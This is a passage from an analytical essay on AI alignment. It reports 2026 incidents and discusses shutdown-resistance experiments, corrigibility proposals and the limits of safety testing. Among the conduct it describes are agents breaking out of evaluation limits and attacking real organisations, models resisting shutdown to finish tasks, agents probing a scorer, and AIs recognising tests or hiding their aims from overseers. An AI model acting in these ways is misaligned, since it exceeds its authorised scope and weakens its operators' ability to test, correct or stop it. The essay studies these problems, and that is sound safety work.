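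In the most serious known case outside a laboratory, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills in July 2026. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

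If METR is right about the motive, this looks much like plan B. The agents had a limited assignment, and they went outside it for something that would help them do well. A more ordinary explanation is that training had rewarded high scores, the agents had learned to take an interest in scorers, and the barriers around them were faulty. Both explanations could be true, since rewarding only scores is one way to train something like a maximiser by accident. The incident is weaker evidence for the extreme version of the argument. In plan B, the system takes over power stations to gain one percentage point, whereas knowing how a scorer works could raise a score a lot, so the attack doesn't show that the agents would go to extremes for a small gain.

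Anthropic's disclosure later that month is more ambiguous. Anadolu Agency reported, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If a model is told to attack a practice target and a set-up mistake lets it reach a real one, it may only be carrying out its assigned task on the wrong target. That would be a serious containment failure, but it would not show that the model had expanded its task.

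The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models for unrequested attacks in full simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off for Astra, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often the public version would do this.

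The pessimists would expect such a rise, because a more capable system has more ways to go beyond its task. But the figures count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as inclination to attack. If Sol started as many attacks as Astra but failed at most of them, the difference would show only that Astra was the more skilled hacker. A more precise test would keep the model and its instructions the same and vary whether the forbidden action helped with the task. If the model took that action mainly when it helped, the result would support the pessimists' explanation, but if the model took it about as often when there was nothing to gain, a bad habit from training would be the better explanation.

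The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. A chatbot is a much smaller resource than a power station, but this was another case of an agent treating a restriction as an obstacle.

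At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This supports Christiano to some extent, because the company found the fault while it could still hold the model back. It also supports the pessimists' narrower claim that present training cannot reliably produce an AI that does one job and nothing else. OpenAI had known since July that its agents could go far outside an assignment, and two months later its new model still had the same kind of fault.

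## Getting the system to stop

OpenAI was able to stop the September training run in which an agent got around its internet restrictions. A reliable off-switch would make up for many faults in a system's training, because operators could turn the system off, correct it and start again. Pessimists accept this but expect a sufficiently capable AI to interfere with the switch.

### An exception to the rules

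In point 23 of MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning, which chooses actions for their results. An AI that reasons this way has an incentive to resist being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any task (an example of instrumental convergence). Yudkowsky adds that many lines of reasoning against accepting correction may first appear at high intelligence, so a weaker system's good behaviour would not rule them out.

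Point 24 compares making a system corrigible to teaching it a false sum. Suppose developers train a system on arithmetic until it learns the general rules, then try to teach it one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. They could probably reward it until it gave that answer every time. But the system can also double 222, or add 222 to 223 and subtract 1, and its general rules then give 444. The more new problems differ from the ones it was trained on, the more often those rules will override the exception. Yudkowsky thinks that letting operators switch the system off is a similar exception to the general rules for achieving goals.

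One weakness of the comparison is that the right response to a shutdown order depends on the system's goals, whereas the sum has a right answer whatever anyone wants. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related objection that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of them may conflict with staying on. If the operators want to stop the system because it is about to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would also ruin many of the things the system might value. Pessimists therefore need to show that the goals that favour staying on would outweigh the others.

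Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to make the pessimists' expectation more exact with a theorem. They consider a system in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down for good or move to states that it can return to indefinitely. Suppose a set of rewards fits the system's training and favours shutdown here. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of those other states produces a new set that fits the training equally well, because the system visited neither state in training. Under the new rewards, however, a patient enough system would stay on. If there are nine such states, each set of rewards that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that fit the training equally well but do not favour shutdown.

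The conclusion requires all these rivals to be equally likely, and Thorstad denies that they are. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will also not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Language models also generalise from familiar cases to similar ones. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what systems will do, but it leaves open how closely a shutdown order in a dangerous situation would resemble the ones the system was trained on.

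### What the button is worth

Suppose the system values a finished pair of strawberries at 1 and an unfinished pair at 0. It is sure to finish if it stays on, but there is a 0.1 chance that the operators will press the shutdown button first. The developers can choose how much the system values shutting down after someone presses the button.

| Value of shutting down | If it leaves the button alone | If it disables the button | If it gets the button pressed | What it prefers |
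|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | To disable the button |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | To get the button pressed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing in particular |

With a value of 0, the system would give up anything less than 0.1 to disable the button. With a value of 2, it would give up anything less than 0.9 to have somebody press it. This could be worse, because if the system could not reach the button itself, it might do something frightening to get the operators to press it.

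A value of exactly 1 removes both incentives, but also any reason to maintain the button. If the wire came loose and repairing it would reduce the system's expected value from 1 to 0.999, the system would leave it loose.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves general versions of the first two results. If an action slightly harms the task but makes a button press less likely, a low enough value for shutdown makes the system prefer that action. If the action makes a press more likely, a high enough value has the same effect. The value does not have to be exact when interfering with the button means losing a lot of utility. At 0.99, the system would give up less than 0.001 in utility to disable the button, so a lock that required a larger sacrifice to break would be enough. But the smaller the sacrifice, the more exact the value has to be, and a more capable system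 will probably find ways to interfere that sacrifice less. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, without any unusual assumptions about agents.

Soares and colleagues want more from a corrigible system than obedience to a button. It should tolerate or help with its programmers' corrections, avoid manipulating or deceiving them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure that it stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. They study the button as a small model of this larger problem, and set five requirements for the system's goals:

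1. The system shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

They knew of no solution that met all five. They also argue against just adding penalties for deception, because a system that still gained from deceiving people would look for deceptions the penalty did not cover. They say that engineers whose toaster design burns the bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

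### A price that follows the system's prospects

Their main candidate comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI if it turns against people. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the guard, so he suggests making it indifferent to the explosion.

A fixed value of 1 can't keep a system indifferent for long. If mould in the laboratory cuts the expected value of the task to 0.6, shutdown at 1 starts to look attractive. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version in which the value of shutdown moves with the system's prospects. When nobody presses the button, the system gets the value of its normal task, which they call U<sub>N</sub>. When somebody does, it gets the value of a separate shutdown goal, U<sub>S</sub>, plus a correction:

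correction = expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses − expected U<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses

The first term makes up for the task the system will not finish, and the second cancels whatever value it expects from the shutdown goal. After the mould, shutdown is worth 0.6, the same as carrying on. The paper proves that such a system will shut down when somebody presses the button, and that until then it acts exactly as if it believed nobody would.

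That belief causes trouble when the system builds machines. One design might produce strawberries worth 1 with machinery that ignores the button, while another produces strawberries worth 0.999 with machinery that stops safely. Even if the shutdown goal counted runaway machinery as a loss of a million, the system would choose the first design, because the correction would give it the million back. The system fails the fourth requirement for the same reason that it leaves the wire loose. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the AI to want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself.

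The second fault is that the system can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose that a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the system only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not affect the coin. A system that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its operators would press the button.

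Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. They consider the first harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the first fault but makes the system act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Developers also cannot tell the system to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, since it might then use enormous resources to check that it could still shut down, just as it might have done to guard the strawberries.

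Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for a system that is already acting in the world. If it is halfway through constructing a building, it could endanger people by immediately letting go of the heavy machinery. If it first dismantles everything it has started, parts of it will have to keep running for hours or days.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building the system in the second row of the table on purpose. If it escaped its operators' control, it would press its own shutdown button and do no harm, and the operators would learn that it could escape. Goldstein and Robinson think there is no serious danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down. But to get any strawberries, developers would have to keep the button out of its reach until it had finished the work, and until then it would have a reason to look for a quicker way to get someone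 to press it.

### A system that is unsure what people want

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning changes the system's information rather than the value it assigns to the button. The system tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it can learn about them from an attempt to stop it.

For example, the system might think that its plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth 1 to people and a 0.1 chance of being worth −1, while stopping is worth 0. If it goes ahead without letting the operators stop it, the expected value is 0.8. If the operators know whether the plan is good and it lets them stop a bad one, the expected value is 0.9, so it doesn't disable the stop button. But if they would also stop more than one in nine good plans by mistake, ignoring them has the higher expected value.

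*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when a human and an AI each have information the other lacks. Even an AI with exactly the same payoff as the human may then avoid shutdown. Giving either of them more information may make the AI defer to the human more often or less often, so developers can't assume that an AI will defer more to better-informed operators.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an AI let people stop it. They imagined an AI that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, as its programmers have defined it. It would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants worked better and would want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

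Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. He thinks that systems of this kind, which plan and also accept many corrections, should cast some doubt on the claim that corrigibility is unnatural. Parents are much more capable than their small children, yet they stop if they are hurting a child and it cries. Shah thinks the same can happen between people and a much smarter AI, as long as the people know something relevant that the AI does not. An opponent answered that the parents have only learned a new fact and have not changed their goals, and that parents often overrule their children. As an AI got better at predicting what people wanted, it would learn less from their protests. Shah's example does show that intelligence alone doesn't end deference. But the pessimists are mostly worried about an AI that resembles a parent who doesn't care whether the child is in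 pain, and the example offers little evidence about that case.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has asked more generally which agents would leave a button alone. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind his first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
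- It does not care how probability is divided among results it regards as equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. His other theorems concern agents that have to give something up to interfere with the button, and suggest that more patient agents will give up more.

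Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes the last assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it dislikes defying people or because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. Thornley argues that training an AI to dislike interfering with its button would be difficult. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this dislike only if the AI was already disposed to ignore people's urgent warnings. The theorem therefore narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because pessimists expect AI to have that disposition and must defend this expectation with the arguments about training.

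Thornley's own solution is to drop a different, less noticeable assumption, that an agent always ranks two outcomes or regards them as equal. He wants agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers two strawberries in a month to one strawberry in a month, but has no preference between one strawberry in a day and two in a month.

Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee should choose the tea if it comes with a free biscuit. But an extra ten pounds a year for the lawyer probably won't decide the matter for someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music. Similarly, an AI that regards shutdown and survival as equally good will start to interfere with shutdown as soon as its prospects improve slightly, whereas an AI that cannot rank them may still have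 no preference after such a change. Developers therefore do not have to make the two exactly equal in value.

The agent also needs a reason not to spend effort disabling the button. Under Thornley's approach, it judges each plan separately for each length of time it might run. If the effort of disabling the button made the agent 0.001 worse off whether it ran for a short or a long time, it would leave the button alone. By the same reasoning, it would not spend effort fixing a loose wire unless the developers gave it another reason to.

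Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly like this in gridworlds where they collect coins and can change how long the game lasts. The agents scored close to the maximum on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent chooses each possible game length equally often. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

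Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents give up too much reward. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent will choose the long game. A perfectly neutral agent chooses it half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet both agents get the maximum score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to prison, and forgets that not paying makes prison more likely. The lost reward would be a serious problem for a company selling an AI assistant. Someone who only wants two strawberries and a machine that stops might accept it, and would worry more about whether a habit learned in a gridworld would last in a powerful system.

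### Putting the task last

In 2025, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed a way to meet the requirements of the 2015 paper by replacing a single score with five, in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects, in a version of the impact penalties that Turner and others had developed.
5. Do the task.

No gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. A system with these priorities would give up the 0.001 to mend the wire, and the whole value of the strawberries if necessary.

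Nayebi proves that in an off-switch game with private information, the best policy for such a system is corrigible, regardless of how rational the human is. The result extends to games with many steps and to agents that the system creates. If the system has learned its priorities imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors instead of exponentially. He also proves that a single unrestricted score can't give the same guarantee. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which the AI tries to satisfy human preferences. "Non-Archimedean" refers to values so far apart that no amount of the lesser can outweigh the greater.

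One reader doubted that strict priorities would work in practice, because almost anything a system does might change the chance of some failure of deference by one in a billion. If the system put that chance before everything else, it would never get to the strawberry task. Nayebi answered that the four safety items test only the next step and involve no long-range predictions. The system passes the first, for instance, whenever it waits for approval. The reader agreed that this works in theory, but thought the challenge was to get an actual AI to be so short-sighted about safety while it plans far ahead for its task.

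Another reader asked why the list does not include "don't kill all the humans", since dead people cannot correct anything. Nayebi said that the fourth item covers this, because killing everyone would remove so many chances to intervene later. The reader thought fourth place was rather low for this. Both exchanges concern the same limit of the proof. The proof specifies priorities that would produce the right behaviour, but assumes that a system has them at least approximately.

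Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, argued in 2024 for giving an AI corrigibility as its only goal. Such an AI would see itself as a possibly flawed tool and aim to keep its operators able to notice and fix its mistakes. It would make strawberries only because they had asked, so it would have no separate goal that could conflict with stopping. This directly answers the comparison with 222 + 222, because accepting shutdown would follow from the AI's general reasoning instead of being an exception to it.

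Harms has no proof that such a system would be safe, and he considers his formal sketch of corrigibility inadequate. He assumes that corrigibility is a fairly simple idea, and hopes that a system that had learned it almost correctly would help people correct the rest. The main objection is that nobody knows how to make corrigibility, or anything else, the sole goal of a trained system. A system that had learned to please its operators instead of keeping them in control might look corrigible in training, and would have no reason to help them discover that it wasn't.

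### Models that kept working

Experiments have tested what language models do when a shutdown order conflicts with their task. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they would shut down if they asked for the next one. The results first appeared in 2025. According to Thorstad, the 2026 version of the study covers thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

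Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they said shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

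| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| It would shut down before it finished the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it should comply | 84% |
| The same, with clear notice that shutdown took priority | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after the shutdown wiped it | 100% |
| It would shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

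For the first row, Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure to comply, including runs in which the model only looked around or tried to hand in its answers early, so the row does not mean that Gemini resisted 93% of the time. The researchers also gave their clearest instructions to o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and found no resistance in 500 runs.

They concluded that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the results were not good evidence of a drive to survive. Such a drive should have appeared when the model learned that it would be replaced. A member of Palisade's team agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to finish the task, and said that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. Gemini may also have suspected a trick. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply at first, it considered in its written reasoning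 whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. After advance notice, it failed less often, but 89% of those failures included such reasoning.

A commenter replied that the drive to finish the task was what worried him. The models had realised that they could not complete their work if they were turned off, which is instrumental convergence, and then usually decided that an explicit order mattered more. He thought developers could add an order for each such case but could not list every case in advance. He also expected longer training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning. One of the researchers said that reasoning about a single task was enough to explain the results, and distinguished it from a general tendency to seek self-preservation. The commenter saw no need to assume a separate tendency, because in his view a system only has to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

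Another commenter doubted that the original warning was very ambiguous. He argued that a pupil told to do a maths quiz and to let anyone who asks take away the pen would not hide the pen. He suggested testing a model whose goal came from training instead of from its instructions, to see whether it would resist even without conflicting instructions.

The results fit the first row of the shutdown example fairly well. Models often resisted when stopping would keep them from finishing the task, and complied when they had already finished. But they nearly always complied when given clear instructions, which the example does not predict for a system that cares only about its task. Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's study could have done serious harm by staying on, that the study used only one kind of task, and that most of the remaining resistance after clearer instructions came from Grok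 4. The evidence of compliance is also limited. A model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the models named here date from 2025. Google DeepMind likewise does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

### Whether the small target is easier

In point 24 of MIRI's text, Yudkowsky describes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. Developers could build one that wants what humanity would want on full reflection, and so never needs to be stopped, or they could build a corrigible one that does not share human values but still does not take over. He prefers the second plan, though he expects both to fail. He thinks the first is out of reach because what humanity would want is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. He considers the second less unworkable but "still lethally unworkable", because corrigibility conflicts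 with the reasoning that makes an AI capable.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, would have the AI learn its user's preferences directly. She considers this easier than MIRI's approach, which she describes as choosing a narrow task, such as the strawberry task, and then somehow adding corrigibility. She acknowledges that MIRI considers learning preferences harder. But she thinks corrigibility is not a very natural property, and that people don't have a clear idea of it even informally.

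Kosoy's reason is that "what does this agent want?" seems to her to be a natural question with a mathematical answer. She hopes to use the theory of computation to define the difference between a person, who has goals, and a rock, which has none in any useful sense. The AI would then have to identify its user among all the processes in the world and infer the user's goals from past behaviour. Changing the user would not make this easier, because the AI would ignore anything the user did afterwards. Much of this remains unfinished. For example, the AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation run by a powerful creator. Kosoy has proposed a filter for such beliefs but has not shown that it would be sufficient.

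Nayebi supports Yudkowsky with a mathematical argument. He models alignment as humans and AIs exchanging messages until they roughly agree on a list of objectives, and proves that in the worst case the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. Agreeing on five safety priorities would then take far fewer bits than agreeing on all human values. A commenter pointed out that language models already train on about 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which he put at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bits. If human values are mostly in that data, developers only have to point to them. Nayebi replied that his bound applies wherever the system gets the bits. The commenter answered that some bits are much easier to get than others. He has a point, because the theorem doesn't account for how much of the information developers already have.

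Yudkowsky and Kosoy also compare corrigibility with different things. He compares it with everything humanity would want on reflection, whereas she compares it with the preferences of one user, which should be easier to learn. Both could be right if corrigibility is a harder target than one person's preferences but an easier one than humanity's reflective values.

But developers may need corrigibility most when they have got the preferences wrong. An AI that had learned a slightly mistaken version of what its user wants would have a reason to prevent any later correction, since it would see the correction as a change for the worse. The 2015 requirements were meant for that situation. A system that met them would shut down even if its normal goals were badly mistaken. Kosoy's target may be easier to reach, but her AI would have to learn it accurately enough that nobody needed the off-switch.

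## Checking the system before the first dangerous use

Before a company lets an AI run a laboratory, it needs good reason to believe that it has successfully trained the AI to defer to its operators, or to want what its user wants. The survival bar requires this too. Engineers usually gain such confidence by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. In point 3 of MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that nearly all of the danger comes from having to do without this method on the "first critical try", meaning the first use of an AI so capable that if its alignment failed, nobody could survive to correct it.

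Yudkowsky thinks an AI has reached that level if it can design a nanosystem and has permission to build it, or if it could get onto the internet without permission and either pay someone to mix the ingredients or hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The strawberry task may well be a critical try, because an AI that can assemble living cells to order can probably assemble worse things too. He also thinks that if people could go back four years whenever an AGI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked.

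### Why earlier tests might not count

The argument makes three claims, which need different kinds of support. One is that nobody can correct a failure at a dangerous level of ability. This is nearly true by definition, because an attempt that people could survive and learn from would not count as critical.

Developers also have to run their tests at safe levels of ability, and therefore under the wrong conditions. According to point 10, they cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and penalising it when the operators die. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and its good behaviour then has to carry over when it becomes more capable. Higher intelligence also gives an AI new options, according to point 12, so problems may appear for the first time or come back after an earlier patch. This could happen even with an AI that has never deceived anyone. A strawberry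 AI might leave the equipment in the next room alone only because it has never had a use for it.

The remaining claim is that a capable AI may behave well because somebody is testing it. According to point 31, such an AI can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, even about how intelligent it is. This requires more of the AI, which must have aims its makers would object to, recognise when it is being watched, and be good at hiding those aims.

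In point 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many problems early tests would miss. He treats deception of this kind as one of many problems with superintelligence and, with no other information, guesses that it appears about as early as the average problem. About half of the problems would then appear only after AIs had started to deceive people. He adds in point 14 that some may appear only when an AI can actually defeat its makers. Researchers can build a toy version of that situation, but Yudkowsky expects training against it to produce patches that a superintelligence would break. He also expects several safeguards to fail at once if AI abilities grow quickly (point 15).

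Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which divides history into Before and After. Before, AIs cannot kill everyone or resist changes to their goals. After, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, criticised this division in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and a reader answered him with a passage from the book's online supplement. In the passage, people are considering making a co-worker called Bob dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But in the town he has no army to send against parliament, and the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

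Some critics of *AGI Ruin* would make the test more convincing by controlling what the AI knows. Developers could train it on artificial data about a world slightly different from ours, for example one where certain peptide companies fill every order without checks. If the AI tried to seize power, it would then use a loophole that the developers were watching. The book's supplement accepts that researchers could try to fake such an opportunity. But it argues that they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know that the fake had the same effect as a real opportunity, and that they could not test this theory safely. The strawberry task makes the deception harder, because an AI that has to grow real cells needs accurate knowledge of biology.

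### What passed tests can establish

If an AI has a 1% chance of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing 300 in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So a company that sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

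The survival bar is much lower. An AI with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe on each run would complete five runs without one only about 3% of the time. Five runs without a catastrophe would therefore be enough, at the same level of confidence, to put the risk below Yudkowsky's 50%. But in each run the AI would need a real opportunity to kill a billion people, and no sane developer would give it one. So few runs are needed that nearly all of the difficulty is in testing the AI under those conditions.

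The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the company runs all 300 trials in one simulated laboratory, with the same instruments and similar instructions, it may learn little more than it would from a handful. The trials also would not show whether the AI behaves differently once it controls the power supply.

Test awareness causes a separate problem. Suppose an AI would sabotage 20% of the jobs it believes to be real, and none that it recognises as tests:

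| Share of tests the AI recognises | Average failure rate in the tests | Chance of passing all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 16% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 55% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

An AI that recognises a fifth of its tests would still fail many of the others, so the company would easily catch it. The tests lose their value only when the AI recognises almost all of them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deceptive behaviour, reported that measured test awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. If that figure applied evenly to every test, testing would still be useful. But AIs may recognise the most alarming tests most easily, because in real use people seldom leave an AI alone with an obvious chance to steal its own software. Researchers who look for awareness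 in a model's written reasoning would also miss any that it did not write down.

Barak has helped to study scheming, in which an AI hides its aims while pursuing them. One of his co-authors disagreed with him about what a failure to prevent it would look like. The co-author expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train against the bad behaviour they see. This would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained. Another participant, who doubted the companies' plans, had said he would be more hopeful if models scored close to zero on safety tests, never lied in their reasoning and never deleted whole codebases. A third warned him against aiming for zero, because researchers who do so will treat every fall in the rate as success.

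### Failures on the way up

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and says that Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky does say in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of that information will still apply on the first critical try.

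Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable methods of building AI that would require good behaviour to survive one drastic jump in intelligence, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks that training limits how much an AI can hide. If developers constantly reward AIs for impressive work, gradient descent will select against any that hold back, so before an AI can build nanotechnology, others will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect early signs of what AIs can do, but a weaker reason to expect early signs of what they want, because an AI can always do its best work while hiding its plans for later.

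Christiano replies to point 13 that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, but if they solve it, they can observe the other problems, so those problems don't change the odds much. This reply works if researchers can tell when they have solved deception. A commenter whom Barak addresses as Ryan explained why they might not be able to. Suppose that every scheming AI above some level of ability can hide reliably, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study only the schemers below the first level, which may differ in important ways from more capable ones because they are bad at hiding. Just below that level, when a method seems to work, researchers can't be sure whether it removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at concealing it.

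Barak doubts that AIs will hide so well. He imagines a series of models, each a little more capable than the last and doing more real work, first as an intern, then as a junior employee and later perhaps as the mayor of a town. For people to get no warning, a model would have to develop aims of its own, care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait several generations for one of them to act. It would also have to hide all this perfectly, and current systems "are not perfect at anything". He adds that there will be many copies of each model. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1% chance of giving itself away, there would be about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none did. But copies of one model think alike, so they may all stay hidden for the same reason, just as 300 similar tests may all miss the same fault.

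Barak believes that present alignment methods will not scale to much more capable systems and that researchers will have to develop new ones. He thinks people will have many chances before any failure ends the world, but that they are "perfectly capable of blowing all" of them. Lawfare's review of the book also treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question, which is partly why it calls the book's central thesis unproven.

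One defender of the book replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't matter, because a method has to work across the gap however slowly developers approach it. Before the gap, people can learn from their failures, and after it, a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. A sceptic agreed that the two sides differ but doubted that the difference had to matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another participant thought the difference was obviously important, because an AI that is confident it can take over has an incentive to turn on people, and a weaker one mostly does not. Moving a machine to Australia creates no such incentive, so the sceptic's objection is strongest if the AI doesn't want anything it could get by taking over. The tests are supposed to find out whether it does.

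Another commenter used a simple model to show how a gradual rise in ability could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. An AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days, then tries on day 23. A very careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would have an 82% chance of stopping it and finding out what had gone wrong. The commenter saw many problems with this plan, including that the company would not know the threshold in advance. The commenter also could not say how the company should then train the AI not to try at 23%.

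A commenter whom Barak addresses as Daniel, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that progress will be fairly continuous but expected it to be fast. He said he would change his mind if an AI schemed against its own company, took over a data centre or talked the managers into trusting it, and was then caught in further mischief, because people would learn something about controlling AIs of that power. He did not expect this to happen before an AI succeeded. He also objected to Barak's hope that each generation will be better aligned than the last. Barak had taken some encouragement from Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was both its most capable and its most aligned model. Daniel thought tests miss some kinds of misalignment, which could get worse even as AIs did steadily better on the tests.

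Success on the first critical try would not end the danger either. One reader compared the situation to a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each new generation of superintelligence had a 5% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of one within ten generations would be about 40%. Developers would have time to improve their methods between generations, but each new system would be more capable than the one they had just checked.

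### Help from weaker systems

If ability does rise in small steps, developers could use each system to check the next. Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose fixes well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed and so doing as much in a year as 100,000 people. They would also start with a problem quite like ours, because their first successor could be only slightly more intelligent than they were.

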